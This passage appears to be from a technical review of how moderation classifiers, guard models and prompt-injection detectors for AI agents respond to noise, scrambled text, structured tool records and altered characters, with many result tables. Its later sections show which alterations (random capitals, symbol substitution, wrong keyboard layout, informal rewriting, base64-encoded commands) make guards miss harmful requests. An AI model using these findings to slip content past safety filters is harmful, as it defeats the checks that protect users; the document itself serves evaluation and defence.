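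Chiang and Lee also found that text from other sources differed from the training text in the first layer, and in some cases the difference shrank in deeper layers. The final score may therefore show less of this difference than the early layers do.

### What the constant guess means for moderation

If a moderation classifier falls back on the constant guess, how it labels noise depends on the share of harmful examples in its training data. If 5% of the examples are harmful, the guess is 0.05, and noise passes as safe at a threshold of 0.5. If half are harmful, the guess is 0.5, exactly at the threshold, so the label depends on whatever faint signal remains.

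The fall need not be complete to matter. Suppose the classifier adds a signal from the text to a bias that encodes the label mix, which is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 in the first case and 0 in the second. A clearly harmful message has a signal of +6, and unusual spelling or formatting weakens it:

| Signal from the text | Score, 5% harmful in training | Score, 50% harmful in training |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
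| +3 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| +0.6 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| −0.6 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The classifier trained on 5% harmful text misses the message once the signal falls slightly below half its original strength. The balanced one still flags it when only a tenth of the signal remains, but it also flags a meaningless string whose fragments are, by chance, slightly associated with harm. The theory therefore predicts more misses on unusual text when harmful examples are rare in training, and more false alarms when the training data are balanced. The calculation only illustrates the theory, and real classifiers do not separate so neatly into signal and bias.

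The constant guess depends on the share of harmful examples in the training data, which may differ greatly from the share in real traffic. Developers often collect extra harmful examples because harm is rare, and some give them more weight in the loss. If 5% of the examples are harmful, counting each of them 19 times raises their effective share to 50%. A classifier with a separate output for each category of harm has a separate constant guess for each, which can be very low for rare categories.

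### When the strange examples have their own label mix

Many guards are built on a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, and their fallback may follow a different rule. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) further trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the questions about things the model did not know had only B or C as answers. On new questions beyond their knowledge, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C. The fallback therefore followed the labels of the unfamiliar training examples, not those of the whole training set.

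In a second experiment, the team separated this effect from that of the overall mix of answers by training two models on the same number of "I don't know" answers to trivia questions. One model saw these answers paired with unfamiliar questions and learned to give them mostly when a question was unfamiliar. The other saw them paired with questions at random, and how often it answered "I don't know" did not depend on familiarity. Similarly, when models judged whether an answer was correct, their scores for unfamiliar cases drifted towards whichever label the unfamiliar training cases had carried.

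These questions were unfamiliar in content but ordinary in form, so applying the result to noise strings is again an inference. If the result does apply, it could reverse the base-rate prediction. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training texts (5%) are harmful, and 200 of the 10,000 look strange, of which 180 are disguised attacks. The fallback would be 0.05 if it followed the overall mix, but 0.90 if it followed the mix among strange examples. A guard trained on many disguised attacks and little harmless code or noise might therefore flag anything odd, even though most of its training texts are harmless.

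### Adding a "none of these" class

The constant guess has to share all its probability between "harmful" and "harmless". Developers can give a classifier a third class and train it on noise or other foreign text. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive what an ideal classifier of this kind outputs. If $r$ is the probability that a text belongs to the ordinary training data rather than the foreign examples, and $h$ is the probability that it is harmful given that it is ordinary, the three outputs are

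$$p(\text{harmful}) = r h, \quad p(\text{harmless}) = r(1-h), \quad p(\text{none}) = 1 - r$$

They compare this with a method that keeps two classes and trains the classifier to answer 50–50 on foreign text. Its ideal output for "harmful" is $rh + (1-r)/2$. For a noise string with $r = 0.02$ and $h = 0.6$, the extra class gets 0.98 and "harmful" gets 0.012, while the 50–50 method gives "harmful" 0.502. The 50–50 method gives almost the same score, 0.5, to an ordinary borderline message with $r = 1$ and $h = 0.5$. With the extra class, an operator can tell a borderline message from noise.

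These formulas describe the ideal result for the kinds of foreign text used in training. On other kinds, there is no general guarantee that the extra class will score highest. In Hein's setting, its score changes at a constant rate like the others, and another class's score may rise faster. Rashid and colleagues therefore compute the extra class's score from the squares of the internal signals, with positive weights. Suppose a signal $g$ gives "harmful" a score of $g$ and the extra class a score of $0.1g^2$. At $g = 5$, "harmful" scores 5 and the extra class 2.5, but at $g = 20$, "harmful" scores 20 and the extra class 40. They prove that in ReLU networks such a class has the highest score once the input moves far enough in almost any direction.

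They tested the idea on noise images scaled by 10,000, with a cut-off that accepted 95% of ordinary images. A normal extra class let through anything from none to all of the noise, depending on the dataset and the direction of scaling, while the squared version let through none. The advantage largely disappeared on realistic foreign images. For one standard set of colour images, the normal class let through 5.7% and the squared one 6.0%. Since text cannot be scaled in this way, the normal version may be good enough for it.

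Squaring also doesn't help when signals shrink, because $g^2$ approaches zero along with $g$ and the biases again determine the prediction. Suppose 10% of the training texts are noise with the label "none", and 5% of the rest are harmful. The constant guess is then 0.10 for "none", 0.045 for "harmful" and 0.855 for "harmless", so a new kind of noise that the classifier does not recognise would still pass as harmless. The experiments with Llama 2 suggest a better outcome for guards built on language models. If most of the strange training texts carry the label "none", that label could become the fallback for other strange texts, although harmful texts in odd formats might then receive it too. The next section includes a measured case of such a class.

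Kang, Setlur and colleagues describe another way to let a classifier abstain, which needs no noise in training. Their network predicts the reward for each possible answer: +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming the same class every time would earn 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best single answer to give every time is to abstain. On image data, the network abstained more often as the inputs became less like its training data.

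The same rewards would fail in a moderation classifier if 5% of its examples were harmful. Always answering "harmless" would earn an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, more than abstaining, so the classifier would pass unfamiliar text. It would fall back on abstaining only if the penalty for passing a harmful text were more than 19 times the reward for a correct answer.

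## What do classifiers do with strings that are not sentences?

In theory, a classifier could label a meaningless string with either high or low confidence. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) provides the fullest measurement. It scrambled sentences until people could no longer understand them, and its classifiers mostly gave them the same labels as the intact sentences, with an average confidence of 92% to 99%.

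### Scrambled sentences

The team trained RoBERTa on five public datasets covering three tasks. In the sentiment task, the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In the paraphrase task, it labels two texts as having the same meaning or not. In the inference task, it labels a first text as supporting, contradicting or having no bearing on a second. The team then altered the test texts in nine ways, each meant to leave no correct label. The table covers the sentiment dataset and one of the two inference datasets. It gives the share of altered texts that people judged meaningless and the share that the model labelled the same as before.

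| Change to the text | Meaningless to people | Same verdict, sentiment | Same verdict, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the tokens alphabetically | 94% | 83% | 79% |
| Reverse their order | 96% | 83% | 77% |
| Shuffle until no original neighbours remain together | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| Replace one text of a pair with a sorted copy of the other | 95% | – | 91% |
| Delete the less important half of the tokens | 86% | 83% | 69% |
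| Overwrite that half with an important token | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Overwrite that half with random tokens | 91% | 78% | 63% |
| Reduce one text of a pair to one important token from the other | 100% | – | 80% |
| Generate text with a crude translation system trained on one label | 80% | 75% | 57% |
| Expected by chance | | 50% | 33% |

For the two changes that copy from one text to the other, the inference column shows how often the model answered "supports". Such models tend to give this answer when two texts share words.

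To find the less important half, the team estimated how much the loss $L$ would change if each token were missing:

$$s_i = \mathbf{t}_i^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{t}_i} L$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_i$ is the vector of token $i$, and the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{t}_i} L$ describes how the loss responds to small changes in that vector. The lowest-scoring half was to be deleted or overwritten.

For the human check, three crowd workers judged each of 900 altered and 900 intact sentences. They called 7.8% of the intact sentences meaningless, so a habit of answering "meaningless" cannot alone explain the figures in the table. Other workers tried to classify altered texts, with instructions to reconstruct them as well as they could. They were right 35% of the time on inference and 49% on sentiment, both close to guessing. On intact texts, the figures were 77% and 83%.

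The model did much better. The table counts unchanged verdicts, not correct ones, but RoBERTa was right on 94% of intact sentiment sentences and kept its verdict on an average of 81% of the altered ones. It must therefore have been right on at least 75% of the altered sentences.

The classifier's confidence hardly changed. On sentiment, it averaged 99.75% for intact sentences and 99.1% for altered ones. It showed no sign of returning to the constant guess, which would be close to 50% for two labels of similar frequency. This does not contradict the theory, because nearly all the tokens were familiar and the unfamiliar part was their order.

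The model seems to have relied little on word order. When Gupta and colleagues trained it only on shuffled sentences, it reached about 97% of its normal accuracy on intact inference texts. Larger models were no better at detecting the changes. Averaged over the changes, the larger version of RoBERTa kept 74% of its inference verdicts and the smaller one kept 72%. Two older networks that read words one at a time, in order, kept 73% and 76%.

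### A scrambled insult is still an insult

None of the five datasets concerns moderation, which affects how to read the results. "Idiot stupid a are you" is a reversed sentence, but most moderators would still treat it as an insult. A moderation classifier that kept its verdict on this string would be right, although the study would count that as a failure. The same applies to a scrambled sentence about a library's opening hours, which is harmless in any order.

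The method also produces some of the agreement, because three of the changes keep the tokens that contributed most to the original verdict and damage only the rest. If "awful" remains, for example, a sentiment model can reasonably label the text negative even if the words around it no longer form a sentence.

A classifier that ignores word order could do more harm on ordinary sentences than on noise. "Report him, don't hit him" and "Hit him, don't report him" contain the same words, but only the second encourages violence. Such a classifier gives both the same label, so it will get one of them wrong.

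The study therefore shows that high confidence does not prove that a classifier has understood a text. It provides less evidence about noise strings in the stricter sense, because none of the altered texts was a string of random characters. Apart from the random tokens in one of the changes, they consisted of words and word pieces from real sentences.

### Teaching a classifier to say "invalid"

Gupta and colleagues first tried to reduce the overconfidence with three standard calibration methods. Label smoothing trains the model towards labels of, for example, 95% instead of 100%. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right. Temperature scaling divides the class scores by a constant before they become probabilities. On the inference task, these methods lowered the expected calibration error from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09, but the model kept 80% to 82% of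 its verdicts on reordered text, compared with 82% before.

This is a poor test of temperature scaling, because dividing all scores by the same number cannot change which label scores highest. The other two methods could have changed the predicted labels but did not. Calibration adjusts a model's confidence to match its error rate on intact text, and that error rate contains no information about scrambled text.

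The team then compared three ways of rejecting invalid texts. The simplest rejects any text on which the model's confidence is below a threshold. The second trains the model to spread its probability evenly across the classes on scrambled examples, then applies a threshold. The third adds the "invalid" class described in the previous section and trains the model to assign scrambled examples to it.

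| Method | Accuracy on intact sentiment texts | Invalid sentiment texts caught | Invalid inference texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 94.0% | – | – |
| Confidence threshold alone | 90.4% | 35.8% | 58.0% |
| Training for even probabilities, then threshold | 92.7% | 95.4% | 89.2% |
| "Invalid" class | 92.8% | 96.4% | 97.1% |

A confidence threshold alone fails because the scores for intact texts (99.75% on average) overlap with those for scrambled texts (99.1%). Any threshold high enough to catch most scrambled texts would also reject many intact ones. The "invalid" class works much better, though it lowers sentiment accuracy by 1.3 points.

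However, the class had seen all nine kinds of damage in training. When the team trained it on only one kind and tested it on the others, the results varied widely. A selection, as the share of invalid texts caught:

| Trained on | Shuffled | Half overwritten at random | Half deleted | Generated by translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled texts | 99.6% | 49.5% | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| Sorted copies of the other text | 67.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
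| Texts half overwritten at random | 49.2% | 99.1% | 19.3% | 65.2% |
| Texts with half deleted | 94.4% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 42.0% |

A class trained on shuffled words learned to recognise disorder, which helps little when a text is missing words but the rest are in the right order. Training on texts with half their tokens deleted transferred best, but even that class missed more than half of the generated texts. A developer who adds such a class to a moderation classifier should therefore train it on several kinds of noise and test it on a kind left out of training.

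The "invalid" class creates a further problem in moderation because it competes with the "harmful" class. If the training examples for "invalid" include scrambled insults, the classifier learns to label such insults invalid, and an operator who lets invalid texts through would publish them. The class is safer if the operator sends invalid texts to another check, or if developers keep recognisable insults out of its training examples.

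### Random characters and symbols

A brief search of recent papers found no study that tests a moderation classifier or guard model on strings of random characters or symbols and reports how many it flags. Such a study may exist, but the question has received little attention.

The closest evidence concerns encoded text, which has a hidden meaning. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (*Unread or Unenforced?*, 2026) found little sign that either of two open guard models flags text merely because it looks encoded. If the same holds for meaningless strings, similar guards would mostly classify them as safe.

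A direct test would be easy, because a computer can generate any number of random strings and nobody has to label them. If a guard flagged none of 3,000 strings, its true false positive rate on strings of that kind would very probably be below 0.1%. The rate might differ for other kinds of string. Random letters, rows of punctuation and mixtures of real words with symbols produce different tokens, and the early OpenAI model's reaction to "#" shows that one symbol can affect a classifier differently from the rest. A useful test would report each kind separately and give the scores as well as the verdicts.

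### Harmless records that look like attacks

There is much more evidence on non-prose text, and most of the alarming results come from prompt-injection detectors that protect AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a calendar or a bank's payment system. The tools usually return records with labelled fields, in formats such as JSON or YAML, and the detector checks each record before it reaches the agent. These detectors enforce a narrower rule than moderation classifiers, but they are trained text classifiers of the same general kind.

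Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often 15 of these detectors flag harmless records. To be certain the records were harmless, Liu generated them by executing the correct tool calls for tasks in two public collections, with no attack present and no language model involved. AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, supplied 339 records in YAML. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, supplied 1,533 in JSON. For comparison, Liu used 7,504 harmless passages from emails, web pages and README files (the introductory documents of software projects). The table shows false positive rates for seven of the detectors.

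| Detector | Emails, web pages, README files | AgentDojo records | τ-bench records |
|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Format affected ProtectAI v2 most clearly. It flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but two thirds of the JSON records. Its average across the three sources of ordinary passages (web pages, emails and README files) was 3.8%. The sources were about equally large, which implies that it flagged roughly 10% of the README files, which often contain commands and code. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a record whose only field was the message "Password updated."

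Such errors accumulate over a task. The AgentDojo tasks produced about 3.5 records each. If ProtectAI v2 flagged each record independently with a probability of 30.1%, it would interrupt about 71% of tasks (1 − 0.699^3.5). The measured share was 69%.

But a structured format does not cause false alarms in general. Of the 15 detectors, nine flagged AgentDojo's records less often than the ordinary passages, and 12 flagged τ-bench's records less often. JasperLS flags nearly everything, whatever the format. Qualifire Sentinel raises many false alarms on ordinary passages and almost none on records, which is the opposite of ProtectAI v2's weakness.

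Liu attributes the differences mainly to training data, arguing that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles what it was trained on. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation, since its developers trained it on the kind of material agents read. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 fits less well, because its documentation mentions no such training, yet it raised almost no false alarms on records. It does flag attacks, since its larger version caught 69% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo with false alarms held at 1%. Training on similar text therefore seems to help but not to be necessary.

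Detectors that wrongly flag more records in one collection tend to do so in the other. Liu ranked the detectors by false positive rate on each collection, and the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The collections come from different groups and use different formats, so an operator can learn something from a test on someone else's records, though a test on the system's own records would be better.

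Raising the threshold did not fix the detectors that gave the most false alarms. When Liu set each threshold so that only 1% of harmless AgentDojo records scored above it, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injected instructions and ProtectAI v2 caught 0.5%. On another benchmark, made of emails, tables and code questions, PIGuard caught 95.1% at the same false positive rate. On AgentDojo's records, PIGuard had mostly lost its ability to separate attacks from harmless text, and changing the threshold cannot restore it.

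### Certain in both directions

*Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, tested an injection classifier on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing a file, sending an email or installing a software package. The classifier wrongly flagged 14 of them, all with a confidence of 1.00, so the errors could not be detected from the scores. The paper's explanation is again a mismatch with the training data, which consisted of injected text rather than an agent's actions. With only 50 actions tested, the true error rate could be anywhere between about 17% and 42%. By default, the system bypasses the classifier for action types on which it often fails and sends them to a second evaluator that considers the context. That configuration blocked none of the 50 actions.

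Detectors are just as confident when they miss attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for three injection detectors on a standard test and kept it fixed on other kinds of text, including documents with hidden instructions. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average confidence on the misses was always between 0.99 and 1.00. The detectors were ProtectAI v2 and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2, so even models with few false alarms on records can be confidently wrong about attacks.

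An ordinary calibration test can hide this, just as overall accuracy can hide errors on rare texts. On one set of documents, Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over all texts but 0.907 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so their error adds at most about 0.065 to the overall average.

### Formulas and programming exercises

Guard models that screen for harmful content do far better on mathematics and simple code. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 guard configurations, including Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and eight configurations of Qwen3Guard, on five datasets that should contain almost nothing harmful. A language model answered each question, and the guards judged both the question and the answer. The table gives the highest false positive rate among the 13.

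| Dataset | Highest rate on questions | Highest rate on answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems with formulas | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| MBPP, short programming tasks | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| Dolly, general requests | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 2.86% | 0.97% |

Most of the entries summarized in the first three rows are exactly zero. Formulas and code did not trigger these guards, and the few false alarms occurred more often on ordinary prose.

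The result suggests that the format of code is not a problem in itself, but it does not settle the harder cases. The questions in MBPP are plain English descriptions of a task, so only the answers consist largely of code. School-level programs also rarely contain words or operations that suggest harm, such as commands that stop a process or delete a directory. A guard can classify all of these exercises correctly and still flag the harmless command `kill 4312`. The brief search found no comparable figures for server logs, chemical formulas or other scientific notation.

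Differences in size, training data and task could explain why the injection detectors did so much worse than the guards on non-prose text. ProtectAI v2 has 184 million parameters, while the smallest guards in Ant Group's table have 4 billion and are built on language models trained on large amounts of code. A detector that looks for instructions may also reasonably react to a record or an action that resembles a command, whereas an algebra problem has little in common with a threat. No experiment has separated these explanations by testing both kinds of classifier on the same texts.

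When a classifier wrongly flags strange text, the strangeness may not be the cause. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a paper on cleaning training data for language models, describes toxicity classifiers that gave scores as high as 0.99 to harmless texts because of words related to violence. The same classifiers gave high scores to passages from the Bible, including some without such words. The suggested reason is that archaic language was rare in the classifiers' training data. This is plausible, but the paper gives no error rate for archaic text and no comparison with modern translations, which would have helped separate the effects of style and content.

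### Encoded data in documentation

Code from real projects is a harder test than school exercises. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for skill files, documents that teach a coding agent how to do a particular job. A typical file mixes English instructions with commands, scripts and example code. A malicious one might tell the agent to send passwords to a stranger, so the scanner checks each file before the agent can load it.

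The scanner works in two stages. It first searches the file for 530 patterns associated with attacks, such as a command that reads stored passwords. If it finds none, it accepts the file. Otherwise it cuts out each match with up to 500 characters on either side and sends at most 20 of these excerpts to a language model, which gives the verdict. The team tested it on 1,500 harmless files from public sources and 150 malicious ones written for the purpose, and compared it with two existing scanners:

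| Method | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files caught |
|---|---|---|
| ClawVet (patterns) | 756 (50.4%) | 89.3% |
| SkillScanner (patterns, medium setting) | 261 (17.4%) | 47.3% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 11 (0.7%) | 18.0% |
| SkillGate, patterns only | 406 (27.1%) | 90.0% |
| SkillGate, both stages | 17 (1.1%) | 76.9% |
| The same language model reading every whole file | 26 (1.8%) | 80.4% |

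The patterns alone flag more than a quarter of the harmless files, because legitimate documentation is full of commands and security terms. The language model clears nearly all of these files by reading the surrounding text. But it also clears about 20 malicious files that the patterns had caught. SkillScanner with a language model flags only 11 harmless files but misses more than four in five malicious ones.

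About 13 of SkillGate's 17 remaining false alarms involved base64 in code examples and documentation. Base64 is a common way of writing data with letters, digits and a few symbols, so that "library" becomes `bGlicmFyeQ==`. Programmers use it for images, keys and test data, but attackers also use it to hide commands, so one of the patterns looks for it. It is not possible to tell these uses apart by looking at the string alone, and the language model tended to call it suspicious when the surrounding text did not clearly explain it.

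The figure of 17 false alarms is an average of three runs on the same files, which produced 7, 24 and 20. About seven files were flagged every time, but the verdict on the others changed from run to run, so the results for borderline encoded data depended partly on chance. The team notes that the provider may have updated the language model between runs.

Yang and colleagues limit the harm from these errors by grading alarms by severity. Only about three of the 17 false alarms were severe enough for SkillGate to block the file outright, and most of the others would send the file to quarantine, where a person can inspect it. How much work this creates depends on how common malicious files are. They made up 9.1% of the test files, and 87.5% of SkillGate's alarms were correct. If malicious files made up 1% of 10,000 files, the same error rates would produce about 77 correct alarms and 112 false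 ones.

### Harmless twins

Another way to reduce such errors is to change the training data so that a suspicious appearance no longer predicts the label. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), also from Ant Group, trains a family of guards for AI agents this way. The team defined 185 kinds of risk, including instructions disguised by encoding, requests for malicious code and dangerous use of tools. It then used 74 language models to write pairs of texts, each with a risky text and a harmless one that shares surface features with it, such as vocabulary or format.

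The simple additive classifier from the section on altered characters shows this effect. A symbol found in 90 harmful and 10 harmless training texts raised the score of a harmless message to 0.55. If the developers replace 90 harmless texts that lack the symbol with matching ones that contain it, the symbol occurs in 90 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Its weight falls from +2.2 to ln(90/100), or −0.1, and the same message scores 0.11. The classifier then has to find some other difference between harmful and harmless texts, ideally what they ask for.

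The method depends on the twins being harmless, so a second language model independently labels every text. The team discards any text on which the two models disagree, and a larger model later repeats the check. The team also removes near-duplicates within the risky texts and within the harmless ones, but not across the two groups, because the training needs harmless texts that closely resemble risky ones.

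The guards reached an F1 of at least 0.94 on the team's own tests. The largest guard reached 0.91 on examples adapted from five other benchmarks. These results reflect the whole training process, including translation into more than 130 languages, so they do not show how much the twins contributed.

Some types of risky request also had fewer harmless twins than others. For the fast classifiers that sit on top of the language model, the team had 88,400 harmless twins for 106,265 examples of prompt injection. For malicious code it had 46,562 twins for 147,935 examples, which is fewer than one for every three and the lowest ratio for any type of risky request. The team made up the difference with ordinary harmless texts and examples of other risks, which are easier to tell apart from malicious code than a harmless program would be.

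## How often do classifiers misjudge readable text with altered characters?

Altered text keeps its original label, so researchers can compare a classifier's decisions before and after the alteration. Tests in Polish, Singaporean English, Russian, Chinese and Bangla gave very different results. The most robust classifiers lost one or two points of F1, and the weakest lost 25. A few caught more harmful text after the alteration, apparently because they flagged more of everything. Outside these tests, Microsoft (2026) counted up to 2.37 million messages with invisible characters on a single weekday in one phishing campaign. Layers of its defences that did not look for those characters still flagged more than 99% of the messages.

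### Random errors in Polish

In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 900 Polish texts, most of them replies from language models. The set has 700 harmful texts, 50 for each of 14 kinds of harm, and 200 harmless ones. The team made between 1 and 20 changes to each text, with the number chosen at random. The changes included keyboard slips, dropped or swapped letters, errors typical of scanned pages, and missing diacritics (the marks in letters such as "ś" and "ż"). On average they affected about 8% of the characters, largely because one type of change removed every diacritic in a text.

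To check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, the team compared them with the originals using the internal vectors of HerBERT, a Polish relative of BERT. The average similarity was 97.6%. But the most robust classifier in the test is also based on HerBERT, so the similarity figure and the test result partly measure the same thing. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people could still read the texts easily.

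| Classifier | Macro-F1, original texts | Macro-F1, altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the team's own data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.690 | 0.703 |

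PolyGuard is a family of guards for 17 languages, including Polish. The GPT models are general language models that received a list of the harm categories with each text.

Altering the text lowered GPT-4.1's score far more than any other model's. A classifier that flagged all 900 texts would score 0.438, and GPT-4.1's margin over that score was only about a third as large on altered text as on unaltered text. Better instructions did not help, as the score still fell from 0.827 to 0.506 with definitions of the categories added, and from 0.841 to 0.542 with an example of each category added.

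Macro-F1 combines missed harmful texts and false alarms into one score, so GPT-4.1's could have fallen because of either. A classifier would get the same 0.56 on this test if it missed 390 of the 700 harmful texts and raised no false alarms, or if it caught all 700 and flagged 174 of the 200 harmless ones. GPT-4.1-nano's small gain is also hard to interpret, since changed verdicts on a handful of harmless texts could produce it.

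A high score on clean text was a poor predictor of the score on altered text. The team also trained three classifiers on a larger collection of about 150,000 examples, most of them machine-translated. On clean text the three were almost equal, with 0.935 for HerBERT, 0.938 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.929 for PLLuM, a Llama model adapted to Polish. On altered text they scored 0.879, 0.814 and 0.748. Compared with training on the initial 6,487 Polish examples, training on the larger collection made HerBERT slightly better on clean text but clearly worse on altered text.

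HerBERT also led partly because its first training set came from the same collection as the 900 test texts. On a Polish translation of WildGuard's test, the version trained only on that set scored 0.678, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.784 without further training. A classifier that handles typos well can still perform poorly on text from a new source.

### Noisy Singlish

In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which borrows heavily from Chinese and Malay. They made five copies of each text in a public test set and randomly changed the capitals, punctuation and spelling. The F1 score of their own classifier, LionGuard 2, fell only from 0.871 to 0.856. The score of OpenAI's moderation model fell from 0.640 to 0.522, while that of LionGuard 1, the team's previous classifier, rose from 0.584 to 0.642.

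LionGuard 1's higher F1 on noisy text does not show that noise made it a better classifier, because F1 can also rise when a classifier that misses a lot of harm starts to flag more of everything. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and a classifier flags 45 of the harmful and 10 of the harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.58. If noise makes it flag 60 harmful and 27 harmless texts, its F1 rises to 0.64, but its false alarms almost triple. The team reports only F1 for the noisy texts, so we can't tell whether this happened to LionGuard 1.

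LionGuard 2 is a small classifier with 0.85 million parameters. Its input is the 3,072 numbers that an OpenAI embedding model produces for each text, so much of its tolerance to noise may come from that larger model.

The training data probably helped too. Of the 26,207 training texts, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums, which presumably already contain plenty of misspellings and odd punctuation. The same design had an average F1 of 0.803 when trained only on local comments and 0.453 when trained only on public English datasets. Those figures come from ordinary tests, not the noise test, so they show only that local text helps in general.

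### Fifteen guards in Russian

Neither of these tests separates missed harm from false alarms, but Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report the two separately in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They tested 15 guards, including their own, which they trained partly on altered text. They used 345 harmful Russian requests and 450 harmless ones on the same subjects. The harmless requests on fascism, for example, were about its history. They altered all the requests in eight ways, by changing capitals, adding or substituting symbols, switching alphabets or rewriting the text informally.

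| Guard | Parameters | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, altered | False alarms, original | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 4B | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
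| SingGuard | 2B | 12% | 24% | 1% | 4% |
| Shieldstral | 3B | 13% | 24% | 4% | 8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8B | 26% | 39% | 4% | 7% |
| OpenGuardrails | 15B | 32% | 40% | 1% | 3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.5B | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 32% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

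Twelve of the 15 guards missed more harmful requests when the text was altered. The largest Qwen3Guard model missed 15% of them, up from 8%. The three Llama Guard models missed fewer. The test had only 345 harmful requests, so the five-point improvements of the two Llama Guard 3 models could be due to chance, but Llama Guard 4's drop from 38% to 16% is too large to be chance. It seems to flag altered text much more often, whether harmful or not, since its false positive rate also rose from 7% to 24%.

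The two columns of false alarms are not like for like, however. The harmful requests are the same before and after, but the original set contains 4,234 harmless requests, and only 450 of them have altered copies. Those 450 are harder, because each deals with the same subject as a harmful request. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of them before any alteration and only about 1.2% of the rest. On the same 450 texts, then, its false positive rate rose from 5.3% to 13.9%, a much smaller jump than the table suggests. (This comparison uses a second run of the test, with slightly different rates.)

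Oblakov and colleagues give such a breakdown only for their own guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, but the problem could be serious for Llama Guard 4. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false positive rate on the 450 harder texts was about 3.3 times its overall rate. If the same was true of Llama Guard 4, it would have flagged about 23% of those texts before any alteration, nearly the 24% it flagged afterwards. The fall in missed harm still suggests that alteration made the model more likely to flag text, but it is unclear how many extra false alarms this caused.

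F1 is even less useful here. For the largest Qwen3Guard model, it rose from 0.80 to 0.89 although both error rates got worse. Harmful requests make up 7.5% of the original set and 43% of the altered one, so a larger share of the flagged requests is harmful, which raises precision and therefore F1.

The team that developed HiveTraceGuard-Pro also wrote the test and used it during development. Their guard has the highest F1 of all 15 on the original texts. Each guard ran once. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the other guards react to altered text than of whether HiveTraceGuard-Pro is the best.

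### Capitals, keyboards and informal wording

For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the errors can be compared on matching texts for each kind of alteration.

| Alteration | False alarms | Harm missed |
|---|---|---|
| None, same texts | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Extra symbols | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Symbols in place of letters | 12.7% | 12.2% |
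| Latin instead of Cyrillic letters | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewriting | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Several of these alterations happen by accident. A Russian who forgets to switch the keyboard from English types "ghbdtn" instead of "привет" ("hello"), and the guard flagged more than a quarter of harmless requests in that form. Capital letters alone more than tripled its false alarms, but lower case had little effect, probably because most ordinary text is already in lower case.

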